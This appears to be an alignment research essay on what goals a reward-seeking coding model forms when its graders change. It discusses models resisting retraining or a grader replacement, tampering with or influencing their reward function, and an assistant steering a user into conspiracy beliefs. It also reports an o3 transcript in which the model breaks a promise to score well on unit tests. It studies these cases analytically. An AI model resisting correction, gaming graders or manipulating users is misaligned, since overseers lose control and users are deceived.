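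In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) draw a related distinction between the form of a goal and the behaviour it specifies. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" express nearly the same goal, though the second may be easier to plan for. They also say that goals combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts stretching after learning that it helps.

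Information about a grader can therefore help distinguish the candidate goals. If the model wants to please whoever is grading and learns that C likes comments, it has a reason to write more of them once C takes over. If it wants to write short patches, it has no such reason unless it hopes to avoid retraining.

### When the model learns that B is leaving

Suppose the model is working under reward B and learns that reward C will replace B tomorrow, after today's episode ends. The model could try to influence that decision, for instance by adding a note to its work that recommends keeping B.

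| What the model wants | Reason to resist, ignore or welcome the change | Where the goal gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short patches, as A rewarded | Welcome it if later patches matter, because B's bonus for long ones will end; otherwise ignore it | Whether comments count towards length |
| B's approval in particular | Resist if tomorrow's work matters; otherwise ignore it | What counts as B's approval once B has stopped grading |
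| Approval from whoever is grading | Welcome an easier grader and resist a harsher one if later approval matters; otherwise ignore it | How a point from C compares with a point from B |
| A high score for this episode | Ignore it | Whether the log or the number used in the update matters |
| A high average from A, B and C, weighted equally | Ignore it, because all three standards count whichever is in use | How to put the three scores on one scale |
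| What the developers meant | Welcome it if C corrects a fault in B; resist, or at least object, if C is a mistake | What to do if the developers disagree or have changed their minds |
| Reinforcement and being kept | Resist if training under C would weaken or replace it; ignore it if C would reinforce it equally | Whether a retrained model with different goals is still the same one |

"It wants reward" can therefore describe a model that would resist the change, ignore it or welcome it. The model's response depends as much on how far ahead it looks as on what it wants. Redwood Research defines an episode as the actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match a single transcript. If one reward covered this week's work and next week's, the change would fall within the episode, and a model that wanted a high score for the episode would also have a reason to care who replaced B.

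*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar split among agents that judge each plan by the reward function they have at the time. If the function later changes, such an agent may abandon its earlier plans. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its present function, so that its later actions also serve that function. In one example, the best such agent avoids the user, who could change its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores possible changes when planning doesn't have this reason to resist them.

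Judging each moment by the reward function then in force creates a different incentive. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that an agent can then get more reward by influencing the reward function than by doing the task. If the coding model expected 0.6 per patch from B and 0.9 from C, it would have a reason to speed up the switch to C, or to prevent it if it expected 0.3 from C instead.

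### Did training favour one candidate?

Replacing graders narrows the list of goals. While A was the only reviewer, a short, working patch served nearly every goal on the list, so those goals earned the same reward and training couldn't favour one over another. Once B arrived, the desire for short patches reduced the model's reward, so training could weaken it.

The rewards alone don't narrow the candidates to one goal, though. As long as the developers record scores accurately and training reinforces whatever scores well, a model pursuing any of three goals (approval, a high score or reinforcement) will choose the same patches under all three reviewers. Redwood Research argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible, and that they don't especially favour reward-seeking over the others. Other influences, such as the motives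 the model started with, might still favour one candidate.

The candidates are also undefined in some situations that training never covered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that the approval a reward-seeker has been tracking is undefined when there is no grader. Redwood Research considers it ambiguous what a model that cares only about reward on the current episode would do if it believed there was no such reward.

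The model might act as if it were still in training. For example, it might think there is a 5% chance that someone will grade its work. If no one does, its goal gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, so it would choose the action it expects to score best if someone does. It still has to guess who the grader would be. Once C has retired too, it might write for C, for an average of past graders or for an imagined successor, and its training record may not show which it would do.

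### A role that outlasts its occupant

A goal can still be a single goal at times when nothing fits its description. Someone between jobs has no manager to impress but may still want to impress the next one. Similarly, "whatever grades me" can describe one goal even though A, B and C fill the role in turn and the role is empty on some days.

The belief-change experiments support this view. Models changed their coding style when they came to believe that the grader preferred a different one. A model attached only to the styles that past graders had rewarded would not have changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also argues that capable models have good reason to represent the grader, the user and the developer as roles. The grader assigns the model's reward, the user talks to it and the developer trains it. The researchers included a fictional EU law as a comparison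 because it had no such role in the model's situation.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, a late version of o3 seems to have been trying to work out which standard applied in that episode. It recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated broken promises as failures, and considered admitting that it could not finish the task honestly. It then reasoned that its grader would run unit tests, that the tests would fail, and that this could not be an environment that rewarded honesty, so it decided to break its promise.

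However, the documents in these experiments did not describe one grader replacing another, so the results also fit a model that wants the approval of one particular grader rather than whoever holds the role. To test this, researchers could write documents in which a grader that rewards loops replaces one that rewards list comprehensions, and give a second copy of the model documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies would need to know that the old grader still exists and still has the same preference. A model that follows the role would switch to what the new grader rewards, while one attached to the old grader would not.

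A model may also follow the role only on some tasks, such as agentic ones that resemble its training. This middle view fits the current evidence best, since the grader's influence grew clearly on some tests and not on others. It would mean that one model could belong in different rows of the table depending on the task. But it can explain almost any result if researchers decide which tasks count after seeing the results. To test it, they would have to say in advance which tasks should reveal reward-seeking, and what the model should do on a job that begins as a chat and ends with a test suite.

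### Choosing a standard when the standard changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a similar problem with a person in the grader's place. An AI assistant serves someone whose preferences change, partly because of what the assistant does. The paper's model has one reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and each action can change both the world and the person's state of mind. Any of these functions can score any step, including steps taken while the person had different preferences, so the total reward depends on which functions are used.

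In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, and doing nothing turns him back. Bob's original preferences give −100 for each step on which the assistant shows them and 10 for each step on which it doesn't. As a believer, Bob gives 100 for showing them and −100 for not showing them. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

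| Preferences that score the steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at the start of each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 |

Under the second row, the assistant has a reason to convert Bob, because two steps of approval outweigh his initial objection. If there were only two steps in total, converting him would not be worthwhile, because always showing the theories would earn 0 and never showing them would earn 20. Under the first row, Bob's original preferences are protected, but a believer's preferences would be protected equally if Bob had started as one.

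Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences an assistant should serve, not which goal a trained model has. But the same standards could be a model's goals, with the reviewer in Bob's place. The first row then corresponds to the goal of continuing to meet A's criteria, the second to getting approval from whoever is grading, and the third to getting a high score from a reviewer who judges the whole episode at the end.

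A model that keeps A's criteria doesn't necessarily protect A. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences encourages the ambition, even though doing so will replace them. Likewise, if replacing A led to more short patches, a model whose goal was short patches would have a reason to favor the replacement.

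Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. Others include the preferences the person would have developed without the assistant and a single set of preferences chosen as the correct one. They find that each standard can either encourage unwanted influence or make the assistant too cautious. The most cautious standard permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing.

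Carroll and colleagues argue that if one reward function took the person's state of mind as an input, someone would still have to decide how it affects the score. The most obvious choice is to score each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is the rule that favours converting Bob.

Any fixed way of scoring whole histories can provably become an ordinary reward, provided the state records everything that has happened so far. The reward is zero until the last step, when the learner receives the score for the whole history. A changing reward can therefore always become a fixed one, but only after someone has chosen how to score the histories.

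The reward values alone don't determine which standard to choose. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but wants the nudges once she is energised. Her rewards are identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the assistant to leave Bob alone. Which of these standards a trained model uses, if any, is a separate factual question that experiments on the network might answer, whether or not anyone would have chosen that standard.

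### Can one reward express the changing goal?

According to the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this is true. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

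- It compares every pair of options, though it may rank them equally.
- It has no cycles.
- Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- If one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

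A model that wants approval from whoever is grading can violate the last axiom. Suppose the model assumes that A is grading unless a notice at the start of the task names B. A short patch is worth 1 more than a long one without the notice, but 1 less when the notice is the first step. The factor for the notice would have to be −1, which the axiom rules out.

Showing the active reviewer's name at every step solves this problem. "Short patch, A grading" and "short patch, B grading" are then different steps, so one reward function can score them differently. Pleasing whoever is grading can therefore be a single goal in Bowling and colleagues' sense, even though the patches that satisfy it keep changing.

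The theorem still assumes that the ranking of histories never changes. A model that ranked all histories by A's criteria yesterday and by B's today would have two successive goals, and the theorem would apply to each separately. Bowling and colleagues also allow the ranking to belong to a designer instead of the agent, so a reward that expresses that ranking perfectly might not describe the trained model's goal.

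The first axiom may be the hardest for a changing goal to satisfy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns that writing a goal as a reward assumes that any two experiences are comparable. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. Points from B and C may be just as hard to compare if B awards them for length and C for comments.

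Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, and a model's behaviour could help show which is the case. Suppose the model can choose which reviewer will grade its next patch, and shows no preference between 1 point from B and 1 point from C. If it is indifferent, it should choose C when C offers 1.01 points, provided it notices the difference. If it can't compare the two reviewers' points, the extra 0.01 may not affect its choice. In that case no reward function would capture its goal, although "please whoever is grading" could still guide every patch it writes while only one reviewer is in charge.
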